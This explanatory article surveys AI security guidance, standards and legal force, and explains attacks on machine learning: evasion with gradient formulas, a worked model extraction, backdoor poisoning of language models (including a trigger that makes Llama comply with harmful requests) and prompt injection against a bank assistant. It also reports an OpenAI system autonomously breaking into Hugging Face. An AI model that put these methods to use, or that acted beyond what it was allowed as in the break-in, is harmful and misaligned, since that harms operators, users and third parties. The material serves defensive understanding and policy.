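# Protecting AI systems from cyberattack: international guidance, voluntary standards and the move towards binding rules

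## What is protected and what kinds of rules exist

Security of AI means protecting an AI system, its data and its model from people who want to steal, corrupt, disrupt or misuse them. It is a branch of cybersecurity, and much of the daily work, such as managing access rights, updating software and making backups, is the same as for any other computer system. But a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. An attacker can therefore change what the model does without touching its code. Since 2023, the cybersecurity agencies of many countries have jointly published advice on these dangers, nearly all of it voluntary. Legal duties came later, in the European Union, some US states and US export orders.

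### The parts of an AI system and what an attacker can do to each

Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant inside its app. It rents the language model from an AI developer and adds its own instructions and documents. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) classes the firm that made the model as a Developer, the bank as a System Operator, whoever controls the data as a Data Custodian and the customer as an End-user. One organisation can hold several roles. If the bank retrains the model on its own records, it has adapted the model and so becomes a Developer too, with a longer list of expected measures.

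An AI system starts with training data, including text that the developer gathers from the web and other sources. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting material into that collection. Planting harmful examples there to make the trained model misbehave is what security researchers call data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The UK government warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all. It therefore advises them to record the address of each page they copy and the date, so they can later check whether a page with a bad reputation went into the model. Training data is also worth stealing, since it may include personal records.

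Training turns the data into model weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. A thief can steal the files, or can query the public service many times and rebuild all or part of the model from the answers, which is called model extraction. Both methods appear in the *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), which the US and British cybersecurity agencies, CISA and NCSC, issued with partners abroad. An attacker can also alter the weights to insert a backdoor, and a weights file from an unknown source can carry ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads it. CISA and NCSC tell organisations to handle imported weights as untrusted code, and tell developers to share a cryptographic hash of each model file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone has changed the file.

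The model runs on the developer's own servers or a cloud company's, and the bank reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Most of the dangers here are old ones, such as stolen passwords or floods of requests that make the service unavailable. The UK government wants developers to protect the API with measures such as a limit on how often a customer may query the model, which slows down extraction as well as overload. But the US standards institute, NIST (2025), cautions in a classification of attacks on machine learning that determined attackers with enough resources can get round query limits.

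The next component is the bank's own application, which adds a system prompt (the bank's standing instructions to the model) to every question, and often passages it has just fetched from other documents. NIST gives the example of a "helpful financial assistant" that looks up a company's quarterly results before answering. The model receives all this as a single stream of text, with no separate channels for instructions and data, and NIST traces many of the weaknesses of such applications to this. A customer can type words that the model treats as instructions, and a stranger who has never opened the app can hide such words in a document that the assistant will read. Both are forms of prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. An attacker may use it to obtain the system prompt or confidential documents, or to feed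 false answers to customers. If the bank also lets the assistant send email or make payments, the assistant is an AI agent, and a hidden sentence can trigger a transfer. The British code therefore advises granting an AI system only those permissions on other systems that its task requires.

CISA and NCSC list logs, prompts and user feedback among the assets to protect, along with the model itself. A bank's logs, for example, contain what customers type, including account details and personal troubles. The bank probably also runs models that don't generate text, such as a filter that sorts payments into harmless and suspicious. A fraudster who adjusts a payment until the filter passes it has carried out an evasion attack, in which an altered input causes a trained model to give a wrong answer.

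NIST sorts these attacks by the attacker's goal. Attacks on availability keep others from using the system, and attacks on integrity make it produce what the attacker wants. Attacks on privacy extract secrets, such as customers' data or the model's weights. For generative models, NIST adds misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions, for example to make a banking assistant write working malware.

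According to the same document, modern cryptography often rests on algorithms that mathematicians can prove secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for the machine-learning methods in wide use. Engineers adopt many defences for these methods because they seem to work in practice. A rule-maker can tell a bank which encryption to use but has no equivalent to prescribe against prompt injection, so the guidance relies heavily on process: keeping an inventory, testing before release, restricting permissions and monitoring logs.

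### Security of AI, AI-enabled attacks and AI safety

The bank faces three different problems with similar names. Security of AI covers attacks on the AI system itself, such as someone poisoning or hijacking the bank's assistant. In an AI-enabled attack, AI is the tool and the target may contain no AI, as when a criminal uses a chatbot to write a persuasive email to the bank's staff. AI safety, as many engineers use the term, concerns the model's own unwanted behaviour, such as the assistant quoting the wrong mortgage rate when nobody has interfered with it.

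In a December 2025 draft, NIST distinguished between protecting AI systems, defending against AI-enabled attacks and using AI in cyber defence. The boundary between security and safety is less settled. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes them by intention, assigning accidental failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, but acknowledges that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that the two differ in scope, since safety concerns a whole system and the people around it, while security means enforcing boundaries that somebody has drawn, often around one component. It argues that, by this definition, most of what AI companies publish as safety frameworks is security. In 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a new focus on national security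 and crime.

Some events involve both security and safety. In 2026 an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described a California class action whose plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is not excused because the intrusion was autonomous. The intrusion was an ordinary break-in for Hugging Face but a safety failure for OpenAI, since the unwanted conduct came from its own system. AI security advice applies only partly to such a case, because most of it assumes an adversary outside the system who wants something from it.

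### The organisations that write the rules

Some national cybersecurity agencies are intelligence services or belong to one, while others are separate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence service. Like GCHQ, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) intercept foreign communications and defend their own governments' networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian body that protects federal networks and advises operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's ANSSI, which works under the prime minister, are also separate from the intelligence services. Most of these agencies can advise private companies but have far less power to give them orders.

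Government AI institutes are newer and test models. They include the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that CAISI's head resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

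NIST publishes standards and voluntary frameworks for American industry. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes technical standards with members from industry and government. ISO and IEC, two worldwide federations of national standards bodies, issue joint standards on information technology. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe, often at the request of the European Commission, which needs standards to go with its laws.

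Two groups of states come up repeatedly, the Five Eyes and the G7. The Five Eyes are the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The G7 brings together seven large industrial democracies. Its body for banks is the Cyber Expert Group, whose members come from the G7's financial authorities, according to the UK government's *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025). The group advises finance ministers and central bank governors, and in a September 2025 statement it encouraged governments to monitor the cybersecurity risks of AI (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). Regulation Tomorrow's *Managing AI related cyber risks* (2025) describes the statement as an effort to raise awareness and says it sets neither guidance nor regulatory expectations.

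American documents may call the same technology "AI" or "SI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, a word that elsewhere usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The web page for NIST's draft of December 2025 is now headed *Cyber SI Profile*, while the draft itself still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

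### Instruments from commitment to statute

These organisations, together with companies and legislatures, produce texts of very different force. The weakest stands at the top of the table.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitment | Companies, often at a government's invitation | The company, or an auditor it picks | Bad publicity; at most a claim that it misled the public |
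| Joint guidance | Cybersecurity agencies of several countries | Nobody | Nothing directly |
| Code of practice | A government, usually after consultation | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Nothing directly |
| Technical standard | Committees of a standards body | The user of the standard, or its customers | The firm cannot claim to meet it |
| Certification | A certification body, on the basis of a standard | An independent auditor | No certificate, or loss of one |
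| Procurement condition | The buyer | The buyer | A lost bid or contract, or damages |
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators and courts | Orders, fines, liability |

Companies' voluntary commitments have consistently lacked a clear means of enforcement. Seven US companies made promises to the Biden administration in 2023. O'Brien and Miller pointed out that some of these involved outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It goes further than the 2023 promises by including independent audits and a board-level committee to review reports on internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball noted that Trump named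 the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with wrongdoers, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The omission is significant because the Commission is the agency that can pursue a company for deceiving consumers with a public promise.

Voluntary guidance and codes can sound legally binding. The UK government uses "shall" dozens of times in its code and defines the word as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". A company that ignores a "shall" has failed to follow the code but has not broken the law. "Should" marks a recommendation. NIST warns in a footnote that its own document creates no legal standard, requirement or defence.

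A technical standard has standing because it has passed through a formal procedure, but it is not compulsory. The main example is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026), national standards organisations approved it by vote and had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting standard. That deadline applied to the standards organisations and did not require businesses such as banks to follow the standard. ETSI also refers to a companion text on how to assess whether a system conforms, which assessors need before certification can mean much.

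The ranking is rough, because a government department or large bank that refuses to buy from uncertified suppliers may change a developer's conduct faster than a law with small fines and an understaffed regulator.

### How a voluntary text gains force

Contracts are the most direct way to make a voluntary code binding. Under the British code, a bank is expected to examine an outside provider before hiring it, and is advised to make sure the provider also follows the code. The code also recommends cloud contracts that support its security requirements, and written agreements with users on help after an incident. CISA and NCSC likewise tell organisations to hold AI suppliers to the standards they apply to other software. Once the bank and the developer sign a contract that incorporates the code, each "shall" in the relevant passages becomes a duty that one can enforce against the other. Whether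 the bank can get such a clause depends largely on its bargaining power. A large bank may get one from a small software firm, but would find it much harder to get one from one of the few companies that make the most capable models.

A negligence claim does not depend on any agreement. If an attacker uses the bank's assistant to empty a customer's account and the customer sues, a court in Britain or the United States will ask whether the bank took reasonable care. The customer's lawyers can offer published guidance as evidence of what a careful bank would have done. NIST's footnote does not prevent this, because it concerns the document's legal status, not the facts a court may consider. The bank may be liable even if other banks were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs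 lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. It is unclear how courts will apply such reasoning to AI. Duball cited Anthropic's warning to investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", which the company attributed partly to uncertainty about which laws apply.

Insurers can put pressure on companies before anything has gone wrong. A company applying for cyber insurance normally answers questions about its defences. The insurer can take those questions from a published code, charge more for poor answers or exclude losses that involve AI. A company that answers falsely may lose its cover. How much the code influences companies then depends on whether insurers ask about AI and check the answers.

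Citation in law is the strongest of these routes. A legislature can write a general duty, for example to keep a system secure, and leave the detail to a standard. The European Union does this through harmonised standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. A company may comply in another way, but must then show that its way is good enough. A European standard gains this status only when it is cited. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reports that the text of the White House commitment leaves open whether its measures will one day enter laws or regulations.

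## Before 2023: laboratory attacks on machine learning and the first standards work

Most of the attacks that government guidance describes come from academic research of the 2000s and 2010s. Researchers looked for inputs or training data that made models fail, usually tested them on their own models, and published the method. When agencies began writing joint guidance in 2023, they therefore knew a good deal about the techniques but had few records of criminals using them.

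### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes the input to a finished model. Researchers showed in 2004 that they could get messages past simple spam filters this way. The subject grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) applied the attack to image-recognition networks. The researchers took photographs that the network AlexNet classified correctly and used a computer to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. AlexNet then labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell the altered versions from the originals. Random noise is far less effective. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier still got about half of them right under noise so heavy that people could barely read them, but it got none right after the much smaller changes found by the search.

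In the attacker's problem, a model with weights θ receives an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and the correct label is y. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for a change δ that

maximises L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The bound ε keeps the picture looking the same to a person. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a shortcut that needs only one step:

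δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, and the attacker shifts every value by the full ε in that direction. In one example ε was 0.007, about one step on the 256-step scale image files use for brightness. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture from that example, a panda that the network classifies as a gibbon.

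Such small changes work because there are so many. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the score moves by about 10.5, which is enough to overturn most decisions. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple model to share its weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's classification of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mentions another possible explanation, that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people.

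The formula requires the weights, but an attacker can often succeed without them. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their altered images also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on a separate set of pictures. An attacker can therefore build a substitute model, work out the change on it and send the altered image to the real target. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods that only query the target typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers have also made the attack work with physical objects, using printed spectacle frames to mislead face recognition and black and white stickers to make a classifier misread road signs.

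The main defence, adversarial training, adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the model still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. Progress on harder images has been slower. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten categories, the most robust model classified 93.6% of untouched images correctly and 75.28% under attack, with ε set at 8/255. The best ordinary model reached 99.5% on untouched images. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more categories, the hardened models averaged 73.12% on untouched images and 46.69% under attack, even though ε was half as large. Across four test settings, hardened models were on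 average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on untouched images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

Even these scores are upper limits, because a better attack can lower them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes an ImageNet model that classified 48.4% of images correctly under one common attack, but only 42.4% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four methods. The scores also hold only if the attacker stays within the bound ε. A fraudster altering a payment to get it past a bank's filter has no reason to stay within that bound, as long as the payment still goes through.

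### Data poisoning and backdoors

The earliest poisoning attacks date from 2006 and 2008 and targeted security software. In one, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. The filter's owner would soon notice, because its accuracy would drop for everyone.

A backdoor is much harder to notice. In 2017, Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first one, called BadNets. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a category they chose. The trained network put any picture with the patch into that category but handled other pictures normally, so an owner who tests such a model on ordinary pictures will see nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues describe later variants that work even when the attacker cannot change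 any labels, and others in which the trigger is a physical object, such as sunglasses or earrings worn in front of a face recognition camera.

An attacker can poison a large language model's training data by planting text on the public web. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which suggested that size might protect the largest models. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

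In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

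Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and treated an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

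The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Whether the attack worked therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

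Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers further trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer trains a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, learned to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

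It is unclear how far this applies to commercial models. Writing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes an AI agent leak files under particular conditions may take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the fine-tuning that commercial developers do afterwards. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model tested was also small by 2026 standards. The researchers placed the documents in the dataset themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. The study does refute the idea that a larger dataset dilutes the poison. If the required number stays near 250, a developer that collects more of the web gives attackers more places to put their documents.

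### Model extraction

The simplest case of model extraction is logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions that banks use to score loan applications. The model takes d features of an applicant, x = (x₁, …, x_d), multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant β and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β))).

Anyone who sees p can reverse the last step, because ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the d weights and β, so d + 1 suitably chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

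Suppose the bank's model has two features, income and debt, each scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker first enters 0 for both and gets a probability of 0.269. Since ln(0.269 / 0.731) = −1, β is −1. Entering 1 for income and 0 for debt returns 0.731. The logarithm is now 1, so the weight of income is 1 − (−1) = 2. Entering 0 for income and 1 for debt returns 0.018. The logarithm is then −4, so the weight of debt is −4 − (−1) = −3. The attacker now has the whole model after three queries, regardless of how many customer records the bank used to train it.

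In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that models on commercial services could be copied by querying them. Copying a logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. On Amazon's service, they copied a digit-recognition model with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts. The 2,225 unknown parameters of a small neural network cannot be solved for as simply, but 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

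Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible in general, and that even building a model with the same behaviour can require an infeasible amount of computation. Someone who wants to imitate a large language model will usually settle for an imperfect copy, made by training another model on the original's answers, which is called distillation.

An extracted model also makes other attacks easier. A spammer can test messages on a copied filter in private until one passes. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face recognition model that had learned from pictures of 40 people, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable images of all 40. This took about one-twentieth of the queries that attacking the original directly would have needed.

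### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone whose record was in the data has that disease. Homer and colleagues first described the problem in 2008, for published statistics about DNA, and later researchers studied it in machine learning.

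The attack works because models tend to do better on examples they have seen. In the simplest version, the attacker submits the record x with its correct label y and concludes that it was in the training data if

L(θ, x, y) < τ,

where τ is a threshold such as the average loss on training examples. More accurate versions use shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data, some with the record and some without. The attacker then checks which group the target's answer resembles more.

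Researchers measure the leak with a game in which one side picks a record that may or may not have been in the training data, and the other queries the model and guesses whether it was. The share of correct guesses can mislead when few people were in the data, because false alarms can outnumber correct identifications. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 people were in the data. An attack that identifies 10% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will name 100 people correctly and 990 incorrectly, so most of the people it names were not in the data. If the false-alarm rate is 0.01%, it names the same 100 correctly and only about 10 incorrectly. Researchers therefore look at how many people in the data an attack identifies when its false-alarm rate is very low.

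### Why patches do not work and what defences cost

An ordinary software flaw usually sits in particular lines of code. The maker rewrites them and sends out an update, and customers can check that the flaw has gone. A model's tendency to misread altered images results from all its weights together, so there is no single part to rewrite. Training a new model doesn't reliably remove it either, as Szegedy and colleagues saw when the same images fooled networks trained on separate data. With a backdoor, deleting the poisoned documents leaves the trained weights unchanged, so the developer has to discover the problem and then retrain or repair the model. In extraction and membership inference, the attacker uses the service as any customer would.

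Defences therefore reduce the chance of success or make attacks harder, and many have worked less well than their inventors believed. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs in one study and defeated 13 published defences in another. Some newer methods come with a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the model classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most frequent answer. For some inputs, one can then prove that no change below a certain size will alter the result. The method lowers accuracy and requires more computation.

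Developers can defend against poisoning by searching the training data for unusual examples. This works better when the attacker has planted many of them, so an attack that uses only 250 documents is harder to detect. Even in theory, developers cannot distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data unless they make further assumptions about the attack. Another method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote, which guarantees that a few poisoned examples can corrupt only a few votes. This may suit a spam filter, but the developer of a large language model would have to give up training a single model on all the data.

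A service can hinder extraction by returning only its decision and withholding the probability. Tramèr and colleagues found that their attacks then needed up to 100 times as many queries. At 100 times as many, extracting the neural network that had taken 11,125 queries would have cost roughly $560 at Google's minimum price. Honest customers would also lose the probabilities, which a bank may need to decide which payments an employee should check.

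Membership inference is the only attack here with a rigorous general defence. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. Its strength depends on a number called the privacy budget, also written ε but unrelated to the bound on image changes. The strict definition requires that no result be more than e^ε times as likely with a given record as without it. An attack can therefore correctly identify members at no more than e^ε times the rate at which it wrongly flags non-members. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, which is real protection, but the noise usually makes the model less accurate, so organisations often choose much larger values. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census, which used 19.61 for its published statistics. The factor is then about 330 million, too large to guarantee anything useful,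 though the actual leak may be far smaller than the worst case. Differential privacy also does not defend against model extraction, because it protects the training data, not the model.

### The first standards work

Standards bodies took up the subject in 2019. That October, ETSI (2019) set up a group on securing artificial intelligence, with BT, Cadzow Communications, Huawei, Telefónica and Britain's NCSC as founding members. ETSI said there was "no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI", so the group's first tasks were to agree on terms for the threats, write a statement of the problem and report on where training data comes from and how to protect its integrity. The group's remit also included attacks that use AI and the use of AI in defence.

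ETSI (2020) announced in January that Alex Leadbeater of BT would chair the group, with Kate Reed of the NCSC, a British intelligence body, and Tieyan Li of Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, as vice chairs. The same month, the British government decided to limit Huawei's role in the country's 5G networks.

The group's first report was the problem statement. According to SecurityWorldMarket's *Devising the world's first standards for securing AI*, it examined confidentiality, integrity and availability at each stage of a machine-learning system's life. Electronic Specifier's *Report paves the way for first world standards in securing AI* adds that the report included several real-world cases. The report contained no requirements that a company could claim to meet; those came only with ETSI's later standard.

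ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began similar work at about the same time. In December 2020 it published an advisory report, *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Challenges*, which listed the parts of an AI system and the threats to each. A second advisory report, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, followed a year later and matched threats with security measures.

In the United States, NIST released a first draft of a taxonomy of attacks in October 2019 and a substantially new draft in March 2023. It published the first final edition on 4 January 2024 and the current one on 24 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats (NIST.AI.100-2 E2025)*. The first edition's stated purpose was to give later standards and practice guides a common language (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024). The 2025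 edition has six authors, including one from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and one from its British counterpart.

The current edition treats predictive models, such as a payment filter, separately from generative ones, for which it adds prompt injection. Each kind of attack has an identification number, so that a test report and a purchase contract can refer to the same thing. The taxonomy also sorts attacks on predictive models by what the attacker must be able to do. Extraction requires only the ability to send queries, while a backdoor like BadNets requires the attacker to influence the training data and later present the trigger. If a bank trains its filter only on records that outsiders cannot alter, it prevents them from poisoning the data, but does not prevent evasion or extraction.

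### Official concern and the few known incidents

Judging by these texts, officials regarded the attacks as a growing danger that had so far caused little damage. ETSI presented its group in 2019 as a way to anticipate problems. Even in 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that the sophistication and impact of attacks were "increasing steadily", but acknowledged that researchers had shown many of them only in the laboratory and that poisoning was difficult in practice.

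Three documented cases of poisoning involved systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. At around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to teach its spam filter to let malicious messages through. In the third case, somebody submitted many slightly different samples of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, so that it would misclassify them. These cases are a poor guide to the risk for a model whose developer fixes the training data before release.

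Evasion has a longer record, but the recorded attacks hardly resemble those in the research. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many by people seeking unemployment benefits that were not theirs. They wore masks or showed the camera deepfakes or pictures of someone else. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same company's face recognition, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have used an optimisation method like those in the research.

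Few cases may be known partly because these attacks are hard to detect, and a company that finds a backdoor has little reason to announce it. But the known cases suggest that criminals use the easiest method that works, which for most of them was not a gradient-based attack. Without a record of losses, officials could describe what an attacker might do to a bank's model but had little basis for telling the bank how much to spend on preventing it. NIST's taxonomy deliberately leaves that decision to each organisation.

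## 2023: eighteen countries agree on guidelines, and why they acted together

Governments acted before there was a record of losses. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies hurried to build language models into their products, and security officials feared a repeat of the security mistakes of the 1990s. Lindy Cameron, the head of Britain's NCSC, drew that comparison in a speech in June 2023 (Cameron, 2023, *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*). She said attackers were still exploiting weaknesses as old as the internet, and argued that developers must build security into AI from the start because nobody could rely on adding it later. Agencies call this principle "secure by design", meaning that the maker takes care of security instead of leaving it to the customer. Four agreements on AI followed between July and November. Cybersecurity agencies wrote only the last,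 which covered security in far more detail than the others.

### From company promises to the Bletchley summit

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. In one, set out in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), they agreed to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, store them in "an appropriately secure environment", limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insiders who might leak them. In another, they agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

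The promise on weights applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any released by that July. It therefore did not cover the weights of existing models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which the text named as examples. Each company also decided for itself what counted as appropriately secure.

Fear of foreign theft was one motive. Paul Nakasone, head of the NSA, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, according to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The government had already briefed the companies on such threats. Ee and O'Brien also pointed out that the companies agreed to release weights "only when intended" but did not say how they would decide, and that Meta already let anyone download some of its most advanced models.

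The companies meant their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises were valuable only as a step towards binding rules. Ee and O'Brien thought they might equally get in the way of regulation.

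The G7 adopted much of the American wording. At the end of October its governments agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary list of eleven actions. Under the sixth, developers should have "robust security controls", and its passage on insiders repeats the White House text almost word for word. But it also covers physical security and lists algorithms, servers and datasets alongside weights. Developers should also have a process for managing vulnerabilities and regularly review whether their protection still suits the risk. The code also applies to models no more powerful than those already on sale.

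The G7 allows each jurisdiction to carry out the actions in its own way. Forrester's *The G7 AI Guidelines* criticised the announcement for offering good intentions but little detail. The seven governments had agreed on a text before agreeing on what its terms meant in practice, and *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* later proposed a common vocabulary and adjustments that would bring the code into national standards.

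On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with 28 countries and the European Union. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called many risks from AI "inherently international in nature" and said countries should deal with them together. It mentions cybersecurity as an area where powerful models could do harm, but does not discuss protecting the models from theft. China signed the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group without China met AI companies to discuss safety testing, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records.

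The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, written for the summit it hosted, covered security in more detail. It listed eight categories of security practice, from knowing which assets to protect to screening staff. It also dealt with a conflict between security and safety. Independent testers need close access to a model, but putting a copy on a tester's own hardware creates another copy that thieves could steal. The paper therefore suggested that testers work through an interface that prevents copying, unless the developer can be sure of the testers' security.

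### Who agreed to the Guidelines

CISA released *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, its joint publication with the NCSC, on Sunday 26 November, and the NCSC launched the 20-page document in London the next day. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, NCSC official Claire W linked the Guidelines to the summit's emphasis on secure by design and said they built on the July promises and complemented the G7 code. The promises and the code concern the most advanced systems, whereas the Guidelines apply to all machine learning, including a bank's payment filter.

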